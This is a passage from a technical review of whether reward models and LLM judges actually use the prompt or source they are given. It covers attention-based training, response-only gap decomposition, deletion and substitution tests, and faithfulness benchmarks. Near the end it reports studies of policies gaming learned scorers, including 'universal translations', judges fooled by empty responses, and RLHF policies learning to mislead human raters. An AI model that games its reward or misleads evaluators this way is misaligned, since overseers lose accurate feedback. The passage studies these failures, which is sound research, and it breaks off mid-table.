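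These two cases are hand-picked, and each compares scores across different inputs, even though the training loss doesn't fix the overall score level for each input. A test on the RPR dataset, which puts the same two replies under two scenarios that call for opposite preferences, avoids both problems. The reward model failed to reverse its preference in 81% of the samples. A model that scored only the response would fail in all of them, so the scenario did make a difference, but far too rarely. Some failures may come from unfamiliarity, since RPR's scenarios are unlike the conversations in HH-RLHF. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it tests whether the ranking changes when it should.

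### Training the model to attend to the conversation

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual objective. The reward model is trained to maximize

ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + (a/2)[Z(x, y⁺) + Z(x, y⁻)] − (b/2)[J(x, y⁺) + J(x, y⁻)]

The first term is the pairwise loss with its sign reversed. Z is the average attention score that the last token gives to the relevant parts of the conversation, and J measures how unevenly it spreads that attention across the tokens in those parts. Without J, the model could raise Z by attending mostly to a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training set. A language model picks the relevant parts beforehand, from the conversation and both replies. The main experiments use a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. With a much larger a, the reward model gives too little weight to the quality of the reply and trains a worse policy than the standard reward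 model does.

To test AttnRM, the researchers trained policies with PPO against it and against a standard reward model, and had GPT-4o compare the outputs on 100 prompts per task.

| Task | AttnRM policy wins | Tie | Standard policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| Helpful dialogue | 38 | 40 | 22 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 62 | 9 | 29 |

The lead is largest for summaries, the one task with a source, as one would expect if AttnRM makes the reward model use its input. But GPT-4o was instructed to assess the potential harm of the two summaries and pick the better one, not to check whether the post supported them, so a win is only weak evidence of faithfulness. AttnRM's lead also shrinks to 47 wins to 42 against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. With 100 prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

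On four sets of comparisons from outside the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. It scored the meal-prepping reply 2.89 in the original conversation and 1.57 in the edited one, a much larger drop than the standard model's. On samples from RMB, the conversation's share of attention rose from about 14% to 33%, but AttnRM is trained to increase that share. Repeating the deletion and RPR tests with AttnRM would have shown whether the extra attention changes rankings, but Dou and colleagues did not do this.

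### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues began with QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took pairs of responses from two datasets used to train it and replaced each pair's prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The gap between the model's scores for the two responses stayed centered near its original value.

A random prompt gives little reason for a ranking to change. If two answers about laptops appear under a question about baking bread, both are useless and no ranking of them is clearly right, so a sensible scorer might still prefer the better written one. The persistent gaps therefore show that most of the preference doesn't come from the prompt, but not that the preference is wrong. This differs from the RPR result, where the correct preference reverses.

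Write Δr(x) for the reward gap between two fixed outputs under prompt x. Mao and colleagues split it into two parts:

Δr(x) = g + h(x)

Here g is the response-only gap, which is the same under every prompt, and h(x) is the prompt-related gap. Any g would satisfy this equation, so they need a rule for choosing one. Their rule is that the prompt-related part should favor neither output overall:

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − g) = ½

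They derive the rule from information theory. The prompt-related preference should be as informative as possible while sharing no information with the preference that remains after averaging over prompts. The left side of the rule falls steadily as g rises, so exactly one value of g satisfies the rule, and a binary search can find it without training another model.

Suppose a reward model scores Output A above Output B by 3 points given the Leeds source, and by 2 points and 1 point given two unrelated articles. The three sources have equal weight. If all rewards lie between −4 and 4, g must lie between −8 and 8. The search tries the midpoint of this range, computes the average, and keeps the upper half if the average is above 0.5.

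| Range for g | Trial value | Average of σ(gap − g) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 8 | 0 | (0.953 + 0.881 + 0.731)/3 = 0.855 | Search higher |
| 0 to 8 | 4 | (0.269 + 0.119 + 0.047)/3 = 0.145 | Search lower |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | (0.731 + 0.500 + 0.269)/3 = 0.500 | Stop |

The response-only gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are 1, 0 and −1. Output A leads by 3 points under the Leeds source, and 2 of those points don't depend on the source.

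In this symmetrical example, g equals the ordinary average of the gaps, but in general it doesn't. Mao and colleagues describe two responses where the first scores a million points higher under one prompt in a thousand and 1 point lower under all the others. The first response leads by about 999 points on average, although the second scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. Their rule gives a g of about −1, which matches the preference under that 99.9%.

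The share of a preference counted as response-only, two-thirds in the example, depends on the weight given to each prompt as well as on the reward model. In principle, a prompt's weight is the probability that the two responses were written for it. For long, specific responses, that probability is close to 1 for the original prompt, so the rule counts the entire gap as response-only. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. Where they can't compute the probabilities, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the random ones. If the Leeds source in the example had a weight of 0.8 and the other two articles 0.1 each, g would be about 2.7 instead of 2.

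### Changing the order of training

Mao and colleagues use g to decide which comparisons to train on first. At each step, they compute the response-only gap in favor of the preferred response for a sample of comparisons, and update the reward model only on those with a small or negative gap. They return the others to the pool, up to a limited number of times. The gap threshold changes during training.

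The reasoning is that the reward model already gets a comparison with a large response-only gap right without the prompt, so more training on it would mostly strengthen whatever cue the model is using. In a comparison with a negative gap, that cue gives the wrong answer.

They first tested this on small, artificial datasets made from SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. In one dataset, the longer response won 80% of the comparisons. Under ordinary training, a reward model with 1 billion parameters soon learned to favor length, and the response-only gaps moved in one direction for comparisons the longer response won and in the opposite direction for those the shorter response won. Reordering kept more of the comparisons won by the shorter response in each batch, and accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

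The other dataset contained the comparisons with swapped labels and an added request for a very long or very short answer. Ordinary training on this dataset gave 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, and reordered training gave 51.6%. Ordinary training without the added comparisons gave 52.0%. Reordering recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it did no better than leaving the added comparisons out. Mao and colleagues say that their method prioritized the original comparisons, so the recovery may come from training less on the added ones and is not good evidence that the model learned to follow the length requests.

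The gains were larger on ordinary preference data. With 300,000 comparisons from a public mixture, the average over RewardBench's categories rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral. In best-of-32 sampling with a reward model trained on SHP, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are much larger than the spread between runs. But RewardBench and AlpacaEval measure general quality, so a reward model could improve on both by learning better cues from the response alone.

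### What other remedies change

AttnRM and reordering may both steer a model toward using the conversation, but neither changes the training comparisons, so a model that scores the response alone can still fit them. AttnRM adds a requirement that a model could meet by attending to the conversation without using it. Reordering changes when the model learns from each comparison.

Robust Reward Model training (RRM), from Liu and colleagues (2025), corrects neglect of the prompt by adding examples that pair a prompt with responses to other prompts. When neither response belongs to the prompt, the label is a tie. The same two responses can therefore appear once under their own prompt, where one wins, and once under another prompt, where they tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each, a scorer that sees only the responses does best by scoring the winner ln 3 (about 1.1 points) higher, for an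 average loss of 0.562. A scorer that uses the prompt can get close to 0.347. This difference gives the model a much stronger incentive to use the prompt than the occasional reversals in ordinary data do.

However, this training rewards the model for recognizing the topic. Outputs A and B are both about job cuts at a plant in Leeds. Labeling them as tied under articles about football or elections would teach a reward model that neither summary fits those articles, but not which summary the Leeds article supports. To learn that, it would need sources that differ in the relevant detail, such as the version with 1,200 jobs and an earlier round of cuts. Mao and colleagues also object that the mismatched examples are artificial and may interfere with the real preferences.

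Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead measure how well a response reflects its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. It learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, on the theory that what the four have in common reflects the prompt and that their quirks of style cancel out. The reconstruction error s is low when the response reveals what the prompt was about. They add it to the pairwise loss:

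loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)])

If the preferred response has the larger error, the term in brackets is positive. The loss is then already lower, so training raises that response's score less. In effect, the trained reward becomes the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

The decoder gave the original response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the error adds something the human labels lack. They also tested whether reward models prefer a long response that stays on topic to a long one that drifts slightly. A standard reward model with 9 billion parameters chose the on-topic response 50.0% of the time, while one trained with the decoder's error in the loss chose it 64.2% of the time.

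This score also measures whether a response is on topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward responses that are related to the prompt but factually wrong, and Output A would be one of them. The method also slightly lowered accuracy on safety comparisons, where the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which departs from what the prompt asks for.

Both groups reproduced RRM as a baseline, so their RewardBench results can be compared. The figures are averages over the benchmark's four categories.

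| Study | Base of the reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |

Each study's own method comes out ahead, which is common when researchers run the baselines themselves. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM's ties to a loss that doesn't handle ties. When comparisons are weighted equally instead of categories, RRM beats their method on the smallest model, 75.5% to 74.5%. The table is evidence that all three methods help somewhat on general comparisons, but it can't rank them for summarization because none of the four categories tests whether a source supports a text.

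Other remedies target the unwanted cues. Tie training adds pairs of responses treated as equally good, so the loss penalizes a reward model that scores the longer one higher. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues (2026) showed that such training reduces overall reliance on spurious features when a policy learns directly from preferences. *Selective Tie Learning* chooses the ties that reduce this reliance most within a limited training budget. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty when another network can predict a named attribute, such as length, format or sycophancy, from the reward model's internal representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits that representation in two and uses only one part to determine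 the reward, while training reduces the information about the reward in the other part.

A scorer that never uses its input could satisfy all of these. Even if it stops rewarding length, it can still reward a confident tone or specific-sounding detail.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers remove one such cue and then train a policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a public reward model, after subtracting a penalty for length:

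r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty increased, the outputs got shorter, as intended, but other things changed too.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
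| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, the trained policy stayed at the starting model's level on the last three measures, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedges first, because hedges take up words and reward models tend to favor confidence. They call the general pattern "reward bias substitution", in which removing one bias redirects the optimization pressure to a cue that correlates with it.

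The rise in confidence fits that account well. The drop in accuracy is harder to attribute, because a small model may need more words to work out an answer, and multiple-choice questions would hardly reveal this. In either case, the penalty shortened the responses but made the policy worse at answering questions.

A test of the reward model alone could miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model with the same correction can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting policy. The correction may succeed cleanly, succeed while another bias grows, shift the bias without any benefit, or remove something useful. All four cases can give identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response, because the best policy depends on both the reward and the starting policy, and the test set may not contain the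 responses that the starting policy makes likely.

They also reexamined a published correction that adjusts rewards for length after training. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models then favored shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong one to check. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points.

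Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than just moved elsewhere. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimizing at least two different starting policies against it, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting outputs as well as correctness. Dou, Mao, Lu and their respective colleagues all optimized outputs against their reward models, but they judged the results mainly by overall preference.

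For summaries, the measurements would have to include faithfulness, because correcting for length can easily work against it. A length penalty would help the unfaithful Output A, which has 21 words, against the faithful Output B, which has 25. It would help the four-word Output D most.

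## Tests of released reward models and judges

Many developers use a reward model or judge that someone else trained. They can test how much it uses its input by deleting or replacing part of that input and comparing the scores. Two large studies of this kind seem to disagree. In one, reward models for math problems worked almost as well without the question. In the other, reward models for general chat nearly always scored a response higher when it was paired with its own prompt than with any other.

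### Deleting the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four released reward models for mathematics. Two are Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1. All four estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Three are process reward models, which score a solution after every step (the study used the score after the last step). The fourth is an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished solution.

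Xu and colleagues had a language model write 32 solutions to each problem, with problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench). They scored each solution normally, then again after deleting the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. With the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of the solutions least. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question plays a smaller part than people assume.

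They show the changes in score only in charts, but give exact figures for best-of-n sampling. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, with n = 16 for the Skywork models and n = 8 for the Llama models.

| What the reward model receives | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No reward model) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
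| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| No last half of the steps | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(The last two figures for Skywork 7B are the correct averages of the four benchmark scores. The averages printed in the paper are slightly off.)

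In the Skywork columns, a math model with 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions. It solves 64.4% of the problems on its own, so the reward model adds only two or three points, which leaves little gain for any deletion to remove. Differences this small are also partly noise. On one benchmark, for example, deleting the last half of every solution raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.0% (with the 1.5B model and n = 8).

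The Llama columns are a better test, because a much weaker model wrote the solutions and the reward models add 8 to 10 points. Deleting the question removes 3.0 points of the outcome model's 10.4-point gain, the same as deleting the first half of the steps and slightly more than deleting the last half. It removes 1.9 points of the process model's 8.2-point gain. On these solutions, the reward models therefore lose about a quarter of their gain without the question, which is less than one might expect.

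A reward model can score a worked solution without the question partly because the solution usually repeats it. From "each of the 4 boxes holds 6 pens, so there are 24 pens", a reader can reconstruct most of the problem and check the arithmetic. A summary doesn't repeat its source, so a reward model without the Leeds article would have nothing to check Output A against.

For the bottom row of the table, Xu and colleagues paired each solution with the question from a different problem. A reward model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions as before, but the Llama models went from beating the generator alone to doing slightly worse. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones also changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K. These reward models can work without a question, but they compare the solution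 with the question when there is one.

### Replacing the prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied replacement more thoroughly, using general reward models. They took responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with two human-rated responses per prompt, and rescored each response under other prompts. Their main results cover six released reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings.

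For the random test, they drew four other prompts from the dataset for each response. Because a random prompt is usually about something else, they also tried the four most similar prompts and four of about the same length. For the hardest test, a language model wrote three related prompts that asked for something different. The table separates Tulu 3, which had by far the smallest score drops, from the other five models. Drops are in standard deviations of each model's normal scores, and the original prompt counts as winning only if the response scores higher with it than with every substitute.

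| Substitute prompts | Drop, Tulu 3 | Drop, other five | Original wins, Tulu 3 | Original wins, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random | 1.09 | 3.16–3.65 | 88% | 94–99% |
| Four nearest by shared words | 1.19 | 2.94–3.38 | 90% | 91–98% |
| Four nearest by meaning | 1.16 | 2.93–3.31 | 88% | 93–98% |
| Four of similar length | 1.06 | 3.14–3.65 | 88% | 95–99% |
| Three related tasks | 1.08 | 1.77–2.55 | 96% | 94–97% |

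Guessing would give 20% with four substitutes and 25% with three. A drop of three standard deviations gives an average response a lower score than almost any response gets under its own prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing the request moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. All six models clearly use the prompt, and their scores depend much more on its meaning than on its wording.

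The pairwise loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, but this probably doesn't explain the drops. When the substitute prompts are random, high and low constants should roughly cancel out. The researchers also ran a control in which a stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.") replaced the response. The original prompt then beat four random ones only 19–21% of the time, about the 20% expected by chance. The large drops therefore come from the mismatch between response and prompt.

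Larger reward models and judges gave similar results on HelpSteer, an older dataset with four rated responses per prompt. A reward model with 72 billion parameters preferred the original prompt 99% of the time. Three open language models used as judges preferred it 86% (Llama 3.1 8B), 94% (Qwen3 8B) and 96% (Llama 3.1 70B) of the time. Size doesn't explain Tulu 3's weaker result, since a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters had a drop of 2.77 standard deviations and a win rate of 99% on HelpSteer2.

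The training objective may partly explain how much a reward model uses the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same data, random prompts lowered scores by 2.75 standard deviations in models trained on ratings and by 2.00 in those trained on comparisons. The smaller drop is consistent with the pairwise loss, which never compares scores across prompts. But two of the three released models trained on comparisons had drops of more than 3 standard deviations, so training on comparisons doesn't by itself prevent a reward model from learning to use the prompt.

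These models also use earlier turns of a conversation. On 163 prompts with several turns, deleting everything before the user's last message changed scores by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model, which is several times the effect of a paraphrase. This is consistent with the deletion curve of Dou and colleagues. They measured how often a reward model chose the better reply, and a score can change a lot without changing which reply scores higher.

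A formatting mistake can make a reward model seem to ignore the prompt much more than it does. Many of these models compute the score at a special marker that they expect at the end of the text. When the researchers left the marker out, the drop in score under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use one. For one of the Skywork models, the drop went from 3.16 to 0.51, so a test without the marker could easily have led to the conclusion that the model mostly ignores the prompt.

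### Removing the prompt from chat

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." This comes closest to deleting the question, but the result was quite different from the one in mathematics.

For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, researchers averaged a reward model's scores and the human ratings over the four responses. Across prompts, the two averages had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. When a fixed instruction replaced the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores gave almost no indication of which prompts had received good responses.

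The original correlations are somewhat flattering, because both averages use the same four responses. When the researchers took the reward model's average from half of the responses and the human average from the other half, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.31. (The human averages for the two halves had a correlation of 0.38, so even people's ratings don't reveal much about the other responses to a prompt.)

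Another of their statistics is the share of a model's score variation that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. It barely changes when the fixed instruction replaces the real prompts. On HelpSteer, it goes from 0.60 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current judge, and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These small changes could easily be misread as evidence that neither judge pays much attention to the prompt.

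Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so their scores can cluster even when the scorer doesn't have the prompt. Clustering therefore doesn't show that the scorer uses the prompt. Without it, different prompts may get the highest average scores. For five of the six main reward models, the correlation between a prompt's average score with and without the real prompt was only 0.01 to 0.20 on HelpSteer. The order of the prompts changed almost completely, though the share of score variation between prompts stayed substantial for all of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do not report how far the Claude judges' scores fall under a wrong prompt, so their figures don't show how much these judges use the prompt.

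### Score gaps under a wrong prompt

The drops in score show that score levels depend on the prompt, but best-of-n and GRPO use only the differences in score between outputs for the same input. A wrong prompt can lower every output's score without changing the ranking, just as subtracting the same constant from each score would.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much a reward model's score rises, in standard deviations, when the human rating rises by one standard deviation among responses to the same HelpSteer prompt. They then repeated the estimate with wrong prompts.

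| Reward model | Own prompt | Fixed instruction | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

A model that scored only the response would have the same number in all three columns, and none of the six comes close. For Tulu 3, ArmoRM and DPA, between a third and a half of the relationship between scores and human ratings remains under random prompts. For the other three, the relationship reverses, so the responses that people rated higher get lower scores. The reversal is probably sensible, because a good answer tends to be specific to its question, so it fits a different question worse than a vague answer would.

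On HelpSteer2, the relationship stayed positive under random prompts for all six models, at 0.06 to 0.23, but it was again weaker than under the original prompts. How much of the relationship remains therefore depends on the data as well as the model. On HelpSteer, the most remained for ArmoRM and DPA, the only two models with HelpSteer in their documented training data. They may have learned which kinds of response people liked in that dataset, but two models are too few to confirm this.

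This is hard to reconcile with Mao and colleagues' finding that a reward model's gaps stayed centered near their original values under random prompts. They tested a different model on pairs from its own training data, which may have given it more opportunity to learn the responses themselves. The HelpSteer numbers also measure only the part of a gap that follows human ratings. A reward model could lose that part entirely under a wrong prompt and still give longer or more confident responses the same advantage as before.

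In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also use the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. They convert it into the model's confidence in its choice, σ(gap), and measure how much that confidence drops when the data changes. If the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, for example, confidence falls from 88% to 62%, although the model still picks the right response. They divide the average drop by its standard deviation to get an effect size, and test whether the drop could be due to chance. Their ten kinds of change imitate ordinary variation, from typos in a user's message to differences in the style of a response.

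This measure is more sensitive than accuracy, but it can't detect neglect of the prompt. If the only change is a typo in the user's message, a scorer that reads only the response gets a perfect result because its confidence doesn't drop. Stability is desirable only when the right preference stays the same, so a test for neglect has to include changes that should reverse that preference, as RPR does with its paired scenarios.

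### Wrong topics and wrong details

The two main studies both found that a wrong question or prompt had a large effect. Their results differ when the real question is missing, probably because a math solution reveals much of its question, while a chat response often doesn't. For example, "Yes, about twice a week" could be an excellent answer or a dangerous one, depending on the question.

Neither study tests whether a reward model catches one wrong detail about the right subject, which is what matters most for a summary. A random prompt is far from the original, and even the nearest prompts in a varied dataset are often about something else. A reward model can therefore pass most of these tests by recognizing the topic. As with RRM's mismatched examples, that doesn't help it choose between Outputs A and B.

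Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to testing details with three more kinds of substitute request, each tested on 170 to 199 prompts: the original request moved to a different domain, a request for only part of the original, and a request for more than the original.

| Substitute | Drop, Tulu 3 | Drop, other five | Original wins, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different domain | 1.22 | about 2.7–3.4 | 97–99% |
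| Only part of the request | 0.70 | 0.96–1.29 | 69–79% |
| A larger request | 0.67 | 0.76–1.19 | about 90–95% |

The drops are much smaller when the substitute prompt is close to the original. This is partly appropriate, since a full answer to a question also answers part of it, and an answer to a narrower question partly answers a broader one. But a 99% win rate against random prompts is still a poor guide to how a reward model handles prompts that differ only slightly.

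The best evidence on whether reward models use details of the input is an experiment in which Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in math problems but kept the topic and wording. The scores still changed a great deal. However, the model had learned from right and wrong solutions, so a mismatched number was the kind of error it was trained to catch. Training on general preferences does less to teach a reward model to detect such errors, because labelers may not check the numbers. The experiment also measured score levels, not rankings. Changing the numbers in a question makes nearly all of its solutions wrong, so their scores could all change together without affecting the ranking.

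A direct test for summaries would score Outputs A and B against both versions of the Leeds article, since each version should favor a different output. A reward model that recognizes the topic but ignores the details would give both summaries high scores under both versions and rank the same one higher each time.

### Tasks with a source

Two benchmarks test scorers on responses that should rely on supplied text. One is ContextualJudgeBench, which Austin Xu, Srijan Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Does Context Matter?*. It contains 2,000 pairs of responses to question answering and summarization tasks, each pair with a source. The researchers built the pairs from existing human annotations and from responses altered by a language model.

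ContextualJudgeBench compares responses on its criteria in a fixed order. A response should refuse only when the source doesn't contain the answer, so that is checked first. If the responses tie, the more faithful one wins, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. Output B therefore beats Output A on faithfulness and Outputs C and D on completeness. The order matters because a judge that weighed all the criteria at once might let Output A's extra detail compensate for its lack of support in the source.

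The researchers tested 11 specialized judges and 9 general-purpose models. Each model compared every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. Independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1, reached about 55%. Because o1 dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, this weak result is a poor guide to how well today's judges would do.

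A low score also isn't direct evidence that a judge ignores the source. The judge could interpret the source correctly and still apply the criteria in the wrong order, change its verdict when the responses switch places, or rely on its own knowledge where that conflicts with the source. A judge could also score well without using the source. Each pair has one source and one correct answer, so traces that the alterations left in the text could be enough to identify the right response. Running the same pairs without their sources would show how much of a judge's accuracy depends on the sources.

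*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages a search tool has found. It tests combining facts from several passages, citing the right passage for each claim, declining to answer when the passages are insufficient, and coping with contradictory passages. Of 45 reward models and judges, the best chose the preferred response about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

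The skills tested in *RAG-RewardBench* are hard to judge without the passages, so it is more relevant to faithfulness than a general chat benchmark. Its preference labels come from language models, and the researchers found that they agreed strongly with human judgments. But if the labeling models sometimes missed an unsupported claim, a reward model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. The 78% figure is also about two years old and shouldn't be used as an estimate of current reward models' accuracy.

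Judges do much better when they are given a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about technical or company documents. Each judge received the question, the answer and a reference answer, but not the documents. For 36 of the 54 models, the scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average score of three human experts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, just reached that level.

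Comparing an answer with a short reference is much easier than searching a long document for support. The reference already isolates the relevant facts, so a judge can score well without being able to find them. In training, a policy may answer questions about sources for which nobody has written a reference, so high agreement when the judge has a reference is not a reason to trust it with a source alone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even with a reference, many judges accepted responses with no content as correct.

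There is less evidence on current judges. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in November 2026, averaging ten ratings of each response from each judge. On HelpSteer, when a judge gave the two responses in a pair different scores, its preference matched the human rater's about 75% of the time. Sonnet gave both responses the same score in 36% of pairs and Haiku did so in 27%, which leaves best-of-n no basis for choosing between them. HelpSteer measures general helpfulness, so these figures don't show how well either judge would compare a summary with its article.

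The same study includes 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and the reward models received every article in full. The study measures a summary's quality by how much of the important content it covers, so Output A's invented round of cuts would not count against it. A reward model that selected summaries with good coverage would do well whether or not it detected unsupported additions.

### Evidence from translation

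Researchers in machine translation met the same problem before reward models for chat became common. A quality estimator scores a translation without a human reference, so it should compare the translation with the source sentence. Sun and colleagues (2020) found that estimators could perform well on existing datasets without the source sentence. Clumsy translations are often inaccurate too, so fluency alone predicts many of the ratings, just as good writing can predict many preferences between summaries. Yan and colleagues (2023) found a more extreme failure in BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that compares a translation with a human reference instead of the source sentence. When they trained translation systems to maximize BLEURT scores, they discovered "universal translations", fixed texts that score highly whatever the reference is. This shows that a scorer can correlate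 well with human ratings on ordinary outputs and still give high scores to an output unrelated to the text it should be compared with.

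## Studies of human ratings

Human preferences have so far been the standard for judging reward models, but people can also favor text that the source doesn't support. Suppose a reward model ranks Output A, with its invented second round of cuts, above the faithful Output B. If the labelers preferred B, the reward model failed to learn from correct labels, but if they preferred A, the labels were wrong and the model learned them correctly.

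Labelers could prefer an unfaithful response because they never opened the source, because they checked the source and missed the error, or because they noticed the error and still liked the response better for its other qualities.

### Missing errors with the source in view

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One error type was inconsistency, meaning that the text misrepresented or changed information from the request. For summaries, the request included the article, so the raters could see the source.

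The researchers varied the style by giving the models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked some of the outputs themselves, as a stand-in for expert ratings. The table omits refusals to answer.

| Style | Inconsistent, crowdworkers | Inconsistent, researchers | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
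| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked fewer errors in more assertive outputs, even though the researchers found more errors in them. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to score assertive text as more faithful.

The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the rise in inconsistency they found could be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain the gap between their ratings and the crowdworkers'. The researchers found about 11 inconsistent outputs in the assertive style. At the crowdworkers' rate, they would have found one or two.

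Haste probably contributed. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a pair typically took them less than three minutes. But they were still paying attention. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different input, and raters scored these lower than the paired output over 97% of the time. Like the released reward models, people easily recognize a response to the wrong prompt, but wrong details are harder to catch.

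Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made the checking harder. A policy built on Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Then 35 experienced readers, with the passage on screen, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading a whole passage would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. The readers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

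The researchers trained one policy against a reward model for this task and another against a general one. The general reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

| Measure | General reward model, before → after | Task-specific reward model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' decisions that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
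| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

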